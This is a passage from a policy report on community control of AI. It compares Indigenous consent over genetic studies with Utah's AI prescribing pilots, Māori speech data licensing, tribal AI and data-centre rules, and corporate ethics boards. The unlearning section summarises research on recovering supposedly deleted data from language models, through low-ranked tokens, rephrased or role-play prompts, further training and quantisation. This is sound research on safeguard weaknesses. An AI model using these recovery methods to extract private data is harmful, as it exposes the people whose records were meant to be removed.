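| Publication | Read, change or refuse a paper | Release of results, such as error rates for a named group | The developer or the buyer |
| Withdrawal | Get samples back and end approvals | Shutting the system down or removing data from it | The developer or the buyer, and sometimes a regulator |

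Procurement is the closest match to the control a community has over a genomic study. A tribe that runs its own clinic can refuse to buy a diagnostic system, just as the Waianae health centre in Hawaii refused studies that needed its staff. The tribe can also demand test results, notice of updates and a right to cancel. But it has none of these powers over a chatbot that its patients use at home.

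Secondary use is harder to police in AI. A geneticist who starts a new study has to write a new protocol, whereas a software update can change how a system behaves without anyone at the hospital noticing. A buyer could treat each major update like a protocol amendment and ask for new test results before accepting it. A bill that Utah officials drafted in November 2026 would require hospitals to record which version of each AI tool they run and on which patients, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). With that record, an outsider could at least find out that the system had changed.

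### Where the match fails

A geneticist normally needs an ethics board's approval before drawing blood, but an AI company generally doesn't need anyone's approval before deploying a system. Medicine is a partial exception because states license the people who practise it. Utah runs a programme that lets companies test AI products under temporary relief from state rules. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the programme is for products that conflict with an existing rule. A company whose system for ranking job applicants broke no rule would have no reason to apply. The applicants might learn about the system only after the employer had paid for it and reorganised its hiring, when changes would be harder to make.

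A community's consent also has little effect if a developer has already copied the data from the web. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) describes training sets with billions of items that nobody can thoroughly screen beforehand. A developer may therefore have a community's stories or health discussions without knowing it. A community can still bargain over data that aren't public, such as clinic records, if the developer needs them.

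The people affected by an AI system may also have no institution in common. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies Elinor Ostrom's research on how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. The arrangements that lasted had, among other features, a clear membership and a right to organise that outside authorities accepted. The Navajo Nation has both. Job applicants rejected by the same AI system usually have neither, and may not know that software rejected them. They would have to find each other before they could refuse anything together. Some affected groups are better placed because they already have a union, a tenants' association or a patient organisation.

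Finally, a community can withhold all its data and still be affected by an AI system. Suppose a lender trains a system on loans made in cities, and the system learns to give lower scores to people who live far from a bank. It will then give lower scores to residents of a remote reservation, even though none of them supplied data. Genetics researchers, by contrast, usually need samples from at least some members of a group to draw conclusions about it. Withholding data from an AI developer can even harm the community, because a system trained on data from few of its members may make more mistakes about the rest.

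### Returning blood and removing data

When Arizona State University returned the Havasupai's blood, its laboratories could no longer run new tests on it. Removing data from a trained AI model is much harder. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, billions of numbers in a large language model, to improve its predictions. Each record may slightly affect many parameters. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that nobody can cleanly find and delete a training example from the parameters, as one could delete an entry from a database.

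The surest way to remove the data from a model is to delete the records from the training set and train a new model from scratch. Training a large model once can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*. Developers could save money by handling many deletion requests in one run. Cost is a weaker excuse for not retraining if the model is small and does one medical task, or if the company is about to train a replacement anyway. But the company would still have to retire the old model, and it couldn't recall any copies people had downloaded.

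Even retraining may not give a community what it wants. Bogen and colleagues note that a developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spider-Man from the training set and the new model might still produce something that looks like him, because models generalise beyond their training data. Likewise, a tribe could get its medical records removed and find that the new model still associated its members with diabetes, because it had learned this from newspapers and published studies.

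Machine unlearning covers cheaper methods that try to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which aims to eliminate the data's influence on the model's parameters, from suppression, which aims to keep certain content out of its answers. A filter that blocks answers about a tribe is suppression because the data still influences the parameters, just as a laboratory that promises to keep blood samples in a locked freezer still has the samples.

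Many unlearning methods partly reverse normal training, which makes the correct answer more likely. They make that answer less likely for the records being unlearned, while trying to preserve the model's performance on a sample of other data.

In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested five methods of this kind. They invented 400 people, gave each a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and trained a language model to memorise the details. Then they used each method to make the model forget some. After one method, the model typically answered questions about the forgotten postcodes with nonsense.

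But the method had often just pushed the correct letters and digits to the bottom of the model's ranking. The researchers recovered up to 97 percent of the forgotten postcodes by picking the least likely letter or digit at each step. That figure is for one method and one kind of data, though other methods also left recoverable information. This kind of recovery requires the model's internal scores, which are available to the company and to anyone who downloads the model.

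Other research from 2026 found different weaknesses. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) reports that a model can pass the standard tests of forgetting and still reveal the information when someone rephrases the question or asks it to play a role. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) note that unlearned models can quickly recover the information if someone trains them further, which is a particular problem for models that anyone can download. Their method targets parts of the model's internal representations that earlier methods left largely unchanged, and it resisted such recovery much better on three datasets.

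Unlearning may therefore improve, but for now it is a poor substitute for getting samples back. A developer who says that a tribe's records have been removed from a model should have to show which attempts to recover them failed, and passing one test is not enough. For example, research from 2025 showed that storing a model's parameters less precisely could bring back facts that unlearning had seemed to remove. Hu and colleagues found that this recovered little of the private data in their experiments, but their own method recovered a lot.

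Group harm is even harder to remove from a model than private details. One person's postcode reveals nothing about a stranger's, so in principle a developer can remove it without disturbing much else. A stereotype about a tribe may come from thousands of documents, none of which states it outright. Bogen and colleagues argue that removal can't target a pattern a model has learned from many different pieces of data.

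A community has to settle more terms before its records are used for training than before its members give blood. It could license its records only for systems that look them up in a separate database, where a deleted record would remain only in logs and past answers. The closed computing environment planned for the Tribal Data Repository would also help, but the contract would have to cover trained models. Otherwise a scientist who couldn't download the data could train a model on them and take the model away instead.

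### Utah's acne prescriptions

On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues acne prescriptions. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients pay $4.99 for a subscription, answer health questions and upload photographs of their face. The system analyses the photographs and recommends a treatment. The system is open only to adults, can choose only from approved skin treatments, and does not handle severe acne.

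Oversight loosens as Utah's pilot of AI-issued initial prescriptions goes on. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports three stages of physician review. According to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the stages differently. In its account, two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage, reviews are weekly in the second, and monthly audits cover at least 10 percent of prescriptions in the third.

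A contract between the company and the state's AI office and licensing division governs the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets the company offer only the services in its approved proposal, and all the parties must sign any change. The AI office can end an agreement at any time for any reason. After a serious incident, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and go back to having physicians review every prescription.

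The state therefore has leverage, but its medical advisers have much less. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard about an earlier pilot only after the system was live. In that pilot, a company called Doctronic used AI to renew existing prescriptions. The board urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. A day later, the Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), on the grounds that physicians were still reviewing every renewal, and noted that the board's role was advisory.

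The board seems to have had more influence over later decisions. It now has a working group that discusses proposals with the AI office, and the office's director, Zach Boyd, told KSL that board members were involved in developing the acne pilot. The state also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list and made it harder for the company to move to the next stage, though the state doesn't credit the board with these changes.

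Patients have no comparable role. The AI office's published review steps involve clinicians, regulators and licensing boards, and anyone else can email comments. The steps don't include an IRB either, even though the office says these agreements are mainly for gathering evidence, which is also the purpose of a study.

### What would a board with tribal powers decide?

Utah has no patient or community board with powers like those of the Navajo Nation Human Research Review Board. The right-hand column below is analysis based on what the Navajo board can do with a genetic or medical study.

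| Decision | Who makes it now | What a board with tribal-style powers could do |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the pilot | The AI office and the licensing division | Refuse, even if the system is safe |
| Changing who can enrol | The company and both state bodies | Vote on any change to the age limit |
| Reducing physician review | The state, using agreed benchmarks | See the cases where physicians disagreed, then vote |
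| Reusing patients' photographs | The company, which may not sell them and can share them only for listed purposes | Require new permission before the company trains another product on them |
| Publishing results | The company and the state | Read the results first and ask for changes |
| Ending the pilot | The AI office | Cancel the permit |

Some of these decisions are likely to come up. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that he hoped to open the service to patients from the age of 13. The Navajo board already handles requests to widen a study's age range. Photographs of teenagers' faces would also raise questions about secondary use, because a ban on selling or sharing them doesn't by itself stop the company from using them to develop its own products.

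The board's most useful power would probably be its vote on reducing physician review. Before the pilot, clinicians had agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations, according to Nolla's figures in ASCO AI in Oncology. The state requires at least 95 percent agreement before a pilot can advance. But if five of the first 100 patients had dark skin and the system chose the wrong treatment for two of them, overall agreement could still be 98 percent, enough to pass, despite a 40 percent error rate in that group. Five patients are too few to prove a pattern, but a board with members from that group could ask for more cases before agreeing to less review.

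The first 100 patients are also too few to reveal rare problems. If a treatment seriously harmed one patient in 200, there would be about a 61 percent chance that none of the first 100 were harmed. By the end of the second stage, after about 600 patients, the chance of having seen no case would fall to about 5 percent, but the AI would already have prescribed for about 500 of them without prior approval.

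Control over publication would be harder to justify here than in tribal research. Patients need to know about bad results, and those results might embarrass a board that had approved the pilot. It would be better to let the board publish its own comments but not block a safety report.

Utah's draft bill relies on clinicians instead. According to Nonalgorithmic, a review would count as meaningful only if a licensed provider judged each result, and could reject it, before it reached the patient. Checking a sample, or checking afterwards, would not count. The later stages of the acne pilot would fail this test, so the system could run them only under a special agreement with the state.

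The bill could also discourage people from serving on a community board. If a system acts before a clinician reviews its decision, patients could sue whoever controls it, and Nonalgorithmic notes that this includes people who can restrict it or switch it off. That might include a board with the power to shut the system down. Few volunteers would accept the risk of a malpractice suit, so legislators would need to exempt them.

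### Does the comparison mislead?

The best argument against the comparison is that tribes are governments and most groups affected by AI are not. The Navajo board can refuse a study because the Nation has laws, courts and land from which it can exclude people. A board of acne patients would have only the powers somebody gave it. In the Utah case, the state resembles the tribe more than any patient group would. It can refuse a pilot, set conditions, demand reports and cancel the agreement, and voters can replace the politicians responsible. An unelected board with a veto could make this system less democratic.

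That is a good reason to be careful about granting vetoes, but it relies too heavily on the state. The Havasupai were citizens of Arizona when researchers at one of its public universities misused their blood samples. Elected governments often overlook small groups, and a state that wants to attract AI companies may be slow to look for harm to these groups.

AI developers also depend less on any one community. Researchers who wanted to study Havasupai diabetes needed the Havasupai, so the tribe had bargaining power. A company building an acne system can get photographs from almost anywhere. This is more like the HapMap project, whose organisers could have replaced one city with another.

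People may also lose more by refusing an AI service than by refusing a study. The benefits of research are uncertain and often come years later, whereas an acne patient could get a prescription now. Boyd, the AI office's director, told KSL that Utah has long waits, high prices and a shortage of health workers. A veto could protect patients from a bad system, but it could also deny a useful one to people who can't afford a dermatologist.

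The Navajo board can take months to approve a study, while software companies may update their products every few weeks. If a board had to approve every update, it would delay safety fixes or approve changes it hadn't understood. It could instead review only changes in which patients or treatments are involved, or in the amount of human supervision.

The comparison could also harm tribes. A company that gets used to consulting "communities" might offer a tribe the same advisory seat as a patient group, even on land where the tribe has the right to make law. Tribes made a similar complaint about All of Us when NIH treated informal listening sessions as consultation.

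*Indigenous Data Governance Offers a Model for AI and Genomics Accountability* (2026) reports a talk by Krystal Tsosie, the co-founder of the Native BioData Consortium, who argued that community consent and mutual obligations would address failures common to genomics and AI. One of her examples was the building of data centres, which need water for cooling, in dry parts of Arizona. The comparison works well in this case because a data centre needs a particular site, and whoever controls the land or water there can bargain over it.

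Controlling access to the reservation and tribal clinics works less well for an app. Part of the Navajo Nation is in Utah, so an adult living there could in principle sign up for the acne pilot by phone. The company wouldn't have to send anyone to the reservation or use a tribal clinic, so the Nation would lack its usual ways of stopping a study. But if the company wanted to sell its system to a clinic that the Nation runs, the Nation could refuse to buy it.

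## How are Indigenous nations and organisations governing AI?

Indigenous peoples have influenced AI most when a company needed something they held, such as recordings of their language or a site for a data centre. Tribal governments have also begun to write rules on using AI, but those adopted in 2025 and 2026 mainly cover their own employees.

### A radio station's archive

Te Hiku Media is a charity in the far north of New Zealand that belongs to five Māori iwi, or tribes. It started in 1990 as a radio station broadcasting in te reo Māori, the Māori language. Over thirty years, its staff built an archive by interviewing elders who were native speakers and recording community meetings. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* says the archive holds about 1,000 hours of Māori speech, and that Te Hiku builds its models only from material people contributed with full consent. Somebody interviewed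 in 1991 can't have had speech recognition in mind, so for the oldest tapes Te Hiku presumably relies on later permission or on people's trust in it.

Te Hiku turned to AI because transcribing the archive by hand was too slow. Its own history, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), explains that the station wanted the iwi's members, 84 percent of whom live outside the region, to be able to use the recordings. In 2018 it won a government grant to teach computers the language. It developed an app, Kōrero Māori, to collect more speech. According to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*, it then worked with a local company, Dragonfly Data Science, to build a transcription tool, Kaituhi.

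Te Hiku has since made a synthetic Māori voice and Rongo, a pronunciation app for learners. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that Te Hiku's speech recognition is 92 percent accurate for Māori and 82 percent accurate for speech that mixes Māori and English. NVIDIA supplied the chips and software, so it has an interest in the result.

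*Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that Te Hiku turned down several technology companies that hoped to commercialise its data. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, thinks the communities the data came from should decide whether anyone uses it, and for what. *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights* (Gazibara) quotes Jones saying that the language had been beaten out of Māori grandparents, and "now they want to sell our language back to us as a service".

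For similar reasons, Te Hiku keeps its archive on its own platform. Its history notes that Google's terms let the company make new works from whatever people upload, which could include training AI.

### What the licence allows

Te Hiku lets outsiders use some of its tools under a kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence. Te Hiku regards itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner, and any benefit from the data is supposed to go back to the people it came from. The data are not openly available, and Te Hiku judges requests for access by tikanga, or Māori custom.

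Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers a service that other software can use to process Māori speech. People may use the service if their intentions fit Māori customs and values, and users keep guardianship of whatever they submit. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, lists prohibited uses, including surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and building collections of Māori language data. Users must sign a legally binding agreement before getting access.

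Te Hiku Media also forbids anyone to use Kaituhi, its transcription tool, to build Māori datasets or language models. Without this ban, a company that couldn't buy the archive could use Kaituhi to transcribe thousands of hours of other Māori audio and train a competing model on the transcripts. As written, though, the ban also applies to other Māori organisations.

Kukutai does not report a case in which Te Hiku enforced the licence against a user who broke it. The documented refusals came earlier, when companies asked for the recordings. Te Hiku could refuse them without a licence because it held the recordings, and the licence matters once it gives someone access.

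Te Hiku's agreement has limited legal force. B2B News' *Treasury put Treaty obligations on the balance sheet* cites a 2024 Newsroom report that New Zealand law cannot protect Te Hiku's database. That is probably too strong for people who signed the agreement, since Te Hiku could presumably sue them for breach of contract, but it is more accurate for people who never signed. Kukutai writes that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy.

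Other organisations have used the licence or similar terms. A New Zealand government lab made the licence the default for Māori cultural content, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. The conditions of a partnership between Te Hiku, the broadcaster RNZ and the archive Ngā Taonga rule out making money from access to old recordings or reusing them in ways the partners have not agreed to (RNZ, 2024).

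Some Māori criticism of this approach comes from people who share its aims. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori ethicist, has described Māori as perhaps the biggest culprits in commercialising the language, citing an online dictionary that charges its users. Taiuru has also complained that nobody speaks up until a Māori business is threatened. Taiuru's *Māori Data Sovereignty Licences* (2021) proposed five new licences based on Te Hiku's, with more attention to traditional Māori models of property. The complaint about commerce has some force, because Te Hiku's refusal to share data protects its position as a supplier as well as the language. But Te Hiku is a charity owned by five iwi, so it has to answer to Māori speakers in a way that a foreign company doesn't.

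### Whisper and the limits of refusal

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Chandran reports that this included 1,381 hours of Māori, more than The Spinoff's figure for Te Hiku's whole archive. Te Hiku had refused to sell its recordings, but this didn't keep Māori out of an outside company's model. Māori speakers also had very little bargaining power, because their language made up only about 0.2 percent of the audio and OpenAI could have left it out without losing much.

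In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, written for Te Hiku's Papa Reo project, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) objected to OpenAI's release of Whisper. Their main questions, quoted by Willison (2023), were where OpenAI got its Indigenous data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to make something from the data and release the result openly. OpenAI did not respond to Chandran's request for comment. Since anyone could download Whisper, OpenAI couldn't have recalled the copies even if it had agreed with the criticism.

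Te Hiku's own recordings were still valuable. *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, Best of AI's summary of the post, says that Te Hiku got much better results by training Whisper further on its own data, but would not use the improved model in its products. If the summary is right, Te Hiku chose on principle not to use a better tool.

Quality is now Te Hiku's main advantage over the large companies. In Scoop (2024), Jones complained that OpenAI and Google had released tools that pronounced Māori badly because no proficient speakers had worked on them. General AI models have improved a lot since then, and Te Hiku's lead may have shrunk. If an outside model becomes good enough for most users, fewer developers will need to sign Te Hiku's agreement.

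Others have tried to have their data deleted or to keep a model from spreading. *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which has strict policies against unauthorised data mining, demanded that AI repositories delete data taken from it. The paper does not report whether they complied. *Māori text to speech model spurns big tech's values* (Telkom University, 2026) describes a voice model based on the speech of a woman named Katipa. Keegan, the researcher who developed it, decided not to release it publicly and is discussing guardianship with the three iwi Katipa belongs to. A Wellington company donated a year of hosting and computing power, so the iwi may soon have to pay for servers as well as decide who can use the voice.

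New Zealand could close some of these gaps by law but so far has only proposals. The New Zealand Human Rights Commission's *AI and Digital Technologies* calls for Māori to have meaningful influence over how AI systems are governed and used. *AI future for Māori stories* (Howell, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Māori Development was still leading policy work on generative AI and Māori culture in May 2026.

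### Tribal rules on using AI

Tribes in the United States can make law, and some have begun to use that power to govern AI. The table covers four measures, with details from Hoskin's *Cherokee Nation prepares for the future* (2025), Tribal Business News' *Cherokee Nation enacts AI policy to balance innovation with cultural protection*, Native News Online's *First Tribal Council to Block Data Center Development on Tribal Lands*, Cherokee One Feather's *Editorial Board holds July meeting, discusses A.I. content* (2026), and Oneida Nation's *Generative AI Usage* (2026).

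| Measure | Who approved it | What it covers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherokee Nation policy, August 2025 | The principal chief, Chuck Hoskin Jr. | AI use by employees and contractors; IT staff approve platforms, and fluent speakers give input on uses of the Cherokee language | Discipline, up to dismissal |
| Seminole Nation of Oklahoma moratorium, March 2026 | Tribal Council, 24–0 | The "advancement" of generative AI, and data centre development, on the Nation's lands | None reported |
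| Cherokee One Feather policy, in place by July 2026 | The editorial board of the Eastern Band of Cherokee's newspaper | Any use of AI in articles, photographs or graphics | None in the policy's text |
| Oneida Nation rule, August 2026 | Oneida Nation Business Committee | AI use by employees and contractors, including on their own devices | Discipline, up to dismissal |

The Oneida rule is the most detailed. Employees need their supervisor's permission to use AI. They can enter the Nation's data only into approved tools and must check the output against reliable sources. They may not track people without consent, or let AI make harmful decisions about someone's job, health care or rights under tribal government without human supervision.

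That last ban protects the people affected by AI as well as the Nation's data. However, the rule doesn't give those people a way to challenge a decision, and the only penalty is for the employee. One clause still has a placeholder for a company's name, so at least part of the text probably came from a template.

The Oneida and Cherokee governments can also influence procurement, because a vendor's product is of little use to them if their technical staff won't approve it. Hoskin does not mention any product that staff have rejected. The One Feather policy is stricter but easier to reverse. In July its board postponed a vote on amendments so that the community and tribal programmes could comment.

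The Seminole moratorium's effect on AI itself is less clear. The debate that led to it was about a data centre, and Native News Online does not describe any effect on software. Read broadly, though, the moratorium might stop a tribal office from introducing a chatbot.

None of these measures would stop a lender outside the reservation from using AI to score a tribal member's application. Michael Running Wolf, who builds speech recognition for Indigenous languages, told Chandran that data collection can also fall outside a tribe's jurisdiction.

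The Minneapolis Fed's *Through data governance, tribes protect “digital land” and build tribal economies* (2026) describes a June 2026 summit where tribal leaders discussed how to build stronger rules. Traci Morris, a Chickasaw scholar who directs the American Indian Policy Institute, compared a tribe's data to its territory. She advised tribes to put their values into ordinances, contracts and land use agreements, because leaders change. By that standard, the Oneida rule looks more secure than the Cherokee policy, because the Oneida Nation adopted its rule under an existing law, while a Cherokee chief signed the policy and a successor could presumably replace it.

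Morris suggested starting with health and financial data, which she thinks tribes can defend most easily and outsiders misuse most often. A tribe that runs a clinic could start by writing limits on AI training into its contracts with software suppliers.

### Refusing a data centre

A nation that controls a data centre's site, water or power can bargain with the developer even if it holds no data that AI companies want. Most of the recent disputes concern hyperscale data centres, the very large ones that run AI and other computing.

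In the Seminole case, a start-up that wanted to develop a data centre on the Nation's land asked the Tribal Council to sign a non-disclosure agreement and a letter of intent. Glen Chebon Kernell, a council representative, instead warned of the proposal at an emergency town hall on March 3. Four days later the Council blocked the project by passing the moratorium, which bars even inquiries and discussions about data centres while it lasts.

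The Council heard mostly the case against data centres, including fact sheets on their harms from Honor the Earth, a group that campaigns against them. The developer had little reason to complain about this because it had asked for secrecy, but a longer inquiry might have shown whether a smaller project could work.

Turtle Talk's *Data Centers in Indian Country* (2026) lists other refusals. In November 2025 the Muscogee (Creek) Nation's council rejected a measure to develop a data centre on a ranch that the Nation uses to produce its own food. In August 2026, after months of consulting its citizens, the Cherokee Nation banned hyperscale data centres on land that it owns or that the federal government holds in trust. Of 1,593 people surveyed, 64 percent opposed building data centres on the reservation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Largest tribe in the US bans hyperscale data centers on its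 lands*.

That ban doesn't cover the rest of the Cherokee reservation, which spans 14 counties. In those areas, the Nation says only that it won't support a project without early consultation. Its task force had trouble finding out how many data centres Oklahoma already has, since one source counted 12 in operation and another 46.

In May, the council of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians voted 11–0 for a pre-emptive, indefinite moratorium on data centers, citing water use and noise (McKie B.P. 2026, *Dinilawigi approves indefinite moratorium on data centers*). The article doesn't mention a specific project or a penalty.

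In Michigan, members of the Sault Ste. Marie Tribe of Chippewa Indians pressed their own government over data centres. According to Chloe Kannan, who organised the opposition, the tribe removed references to data centres from its strategic plan. The chairman said there had never been a proposal to build one. News From The States reports that an earlier plan described the tribe's development corporation as being in a "discovery phase" with an outside firm, which could have happened without a proposal to build.

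Accounts differ on what the Sault board then approved. Turtle Talk describes a resolution in May that supported a state moratorium until Michigan set up a process for consulting tribes. *Sault Tribe bans AI data centers on tribal lands*, from a less reliable local website, describes an open-ended ban that the board could lift only after environmental and cultural studies and a community consultation. The board may have passed both.

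Tribes have less power over data centres on land they don't control. In May 2026, the Shoshone-Bannock Tribes of Idaho passed a resolution opposing data centres on their reservation, ceded lands and treaty-protected areas. Yazzie (2026), in *FHBC issues formal opposition to data center development*, explains that local authorities had already denied the project near Pocatello that prompted the resolution. The resolution therefore can't have caused the denial, but it does warn future developers.

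The Osage Nation has a more unusual source of leverage, its mineral rights. In February 2026 the city of Sand Springs approved a data centre that Google would operate on the Osage reservation. Turtle Talk reports that the developers want the support of the Osage Minerals Council, which controls the oil and gas under 1.47 million acres. As of August the Osage were still debating the project.

### Nations that build their own

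Other nations want data centres, usually ones they own. The Forest County Potawatomi Community opened a $33 million centre on trust land in Milwaukee in 2013 and still owns all of it. A Navajo Nation enterprise runs one in Shiprock that serves tribal and outside customers. In July 2026 the Hoopa Valley Tribe in California opened a centre for its own broadband network, though Community Networks' *Not Living in the Cloud* reports that its manager was careful to distinguish it from hyperscale centres.

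The Colusa Indian Community, also in California, is taking a larger risk on AI. In March 2026 its energy company announced a partnership to develop an AI and energy campus on the community's land, with plans to expand generating capacity to more than 100 megawatts within 18 months. Turtle Talk does not give the financial terms. Owning the power supply should give Colusa more bargaining power than it would have if it only leased out the land, but it will also have more to lose if demand for computing falls.

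A nation that owns a data centre can set terms for electricity, jobs and water, but it does not automatically get a say in how the AI systems its customers run treat people. Refusing to host a data centre has the same limit, since a company that can't build on Seminole land can build elsewhere and offer the same chatbot to Seminole citizens.

### Should Indigenous nations take part in AI?

Running Wolf told the Minneapolis Fed's summit that tribes could invest in AI now or "let AI bypass Indian Country". He compared the moment to 1998, just before the internet became a major industry. Krystal Two Bulls, who directs Honor the Earth, told Native News Online that sovereign nations do not have to take part in generative AI or what she called its false economic promises.

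Hoskin encourages Cherokee Nation employees to use AI so that the Nation won't be a bystander, but his government bans the largest data centres from its land. Using AI doesn't oblige the Nation to give an AI company a site, just as plenty of towns use electricity without wanting a power station. Critics could still call the policy hypocritical, because the chatbots have to run somewhere.

Māori leaders also differ in emphasis. Dan Te Whenua Walker, a technology leader, says Māori should help shape AI and not simply consume it (Tukaki, 2026, *Who Owns the Future?*). Amber Craig warns against handing data to technology companies that "don't care about us" (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*). Te Hiku tries to address both concerns by building AI and keeping its recordings.

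This is harder for a people with few speakers and little money. Venita Wolfe, an Eastern Band council member, fears that ChatGPT will "pollute" the Cherokee language. Withholding good recordings and texts keeps them under Cherokee control, but the chatbot may then learn from poor material online. The Cherokee Nation can't require OpenAI to involve fluent speakers, as it can with its own staff.

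## What power have outside advisers had over AI companies and public agencies?

AI companies sometimes appoint outside advisers, and some cities make their departments consult a commission before buying surveillance technology. Such bodies have kept a feature out of a product for years and probably helped get safeguards added to a contract. But nearly all only give advice, and the company or the elected council decides.

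### Google's council

In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member council to advise it on hard questions about AI, such as the use of facial recognition. The members included a philosopher, a former diplomat and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Walker (2019), Google's president of global affairs, wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that the council would meet four times that year and publish a summary of its discussions. He did not commit the company to following the council's advice, or to asking for it before launching a product.

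Google's AI ethics council lasted nine days. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*, thousands of Google employees signed a letter calling for the removal of James, a council member, because of her views on transgender people, gay people and immigrants. Another member, the economist Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google closed the council on April 4, apparently before it had met, and said it would find other ways of getting outside opinions.

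The council changed nothing about Google's AI. The employees had more leverage because Google needs them, but they used it to oppose the council's membership, not a product. A less divisive panel would still have had no power to stop anything. It also would not have represented the people Google's systems were used on, because Google picked the members and Walker wrote that they spoke only for themselves.

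### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes Tasers and most of the body cameras worn by American police, had a more useful board. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) describes its members as a dozen academics, lawyers, activists and former law enforcement officials. In 2019 the board concluded that facial recognition was not reliable enough to use ethically on body cameras, and Axon kept it off its cameras. Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) also credits the board with getting Axon to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. The resigning members had a reason to overstate their influence, but the facial recognition decision is well documented, and Axon gave up a feature it could have sold.

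The board then spent more than a year considering a plan to put Tasers on drones. In May 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a small pilot, in which police would have used the drone only where they might otherwise have fired a gun. Members knew that Axon could go ahead anyway, so they also worked out what controls a pilot would need.

On June 2, nine days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much larger plan to develop armed drones to install in schools and other public places, along with cameras streaming live video. The board had never considered this use. Its chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup that he had begged Smith not to go public without consulting the board, as its operating principles required. Those principles gave the board no remedy if Axon ignored them.

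Nine of the twelve members of Axon's ethics board resigned on June 6. Axon announced the same day that it was pausing its Taser drone project, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). The resignations brought about the pause after the members' vote had failed to, probably because they embarrassed the company in front of its customers and shareholders. But the members who resigned could not use that pressure again, and they no longer saw Axon's plans in advance.

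The pause was partial. In September 2022 Axon set up a new advisory council, led by one of its own executive vice presidents. By 2023 the company was again describing armed robots as a long-term opportunity, and it bought a Belgian company that makes drones for police and military use. Axon had still not sold an armed drone, and a spokesman told The Markup that the idea was at an early stage.

The facial recognition decision lasted longer, about six years. In December 2025 Axon began a trial with police in Edmonton, Canada, using body cameras that check faces against a watch list of about 7,000 people. According to an Associated Press report in Sentinel Colorado, about 50 officers wore the cameras but were not told of any matches, which staff analysed later. Smith argues that the technology has become much more accurate since 2019. That may well be true, and a board that objected to poor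 accuracy should change its mind if accuracy improves. Friedman complains that Axon hasn't published the evaluations that would show the improvement.

Edmonton police also had a legal duty to consult. Alberta requires a privacy assessment for projects like this one, and the police submitted theirs on the day they announced the trial. The province's privacy commissioner later said the police had failed to get approval, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*.

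### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has given outsiders binding power over a narrow set of decisions. Its Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, hears appeals about individual posts. Under the board's charter, Meta must carry out a ruling to remove or restore a post unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, which Meta must respond to publicly but can reject.

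In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board reviewed a video that Meta had left up in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. The board ruled that Meta had to remove the video, and Meta did. The board also recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months, which would have mattered far more to him, but Meta refused.

The non-binding advice of Meta's Oversight Board has sometimes had a wider effect than its binding rulings. In February 2024 the board criticised Meta's rule on manipulated video as incoherent, partly because it covered only videos made with AI that showed people saying things they hadn't said. Two months later Meta announced that it would label a much broader range of AI-generated material, and cited the board's advice. A binding ruling in the same dispute could only have decided what happened to one altered clip of President Biden.

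Meta's Oversight Board can't stop the company from changing its general policies. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. In April the board criticised Meta for announcing these changes in haste and asked it to assess their effects on human rights. The board still had power over individual posts, and in the same batch of rulings it overturned Meta's decisions to leave up three posts about the 2024 riots in Britain.

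Meta pays for the board through a trust, which makes it harder for the company to punish an unwelcome ruling by withholding money. The members are mostly lawyers, academics, journalists and former politicians. They come from many countries, but users don't elect them.

### How Oakland's commission gets its say

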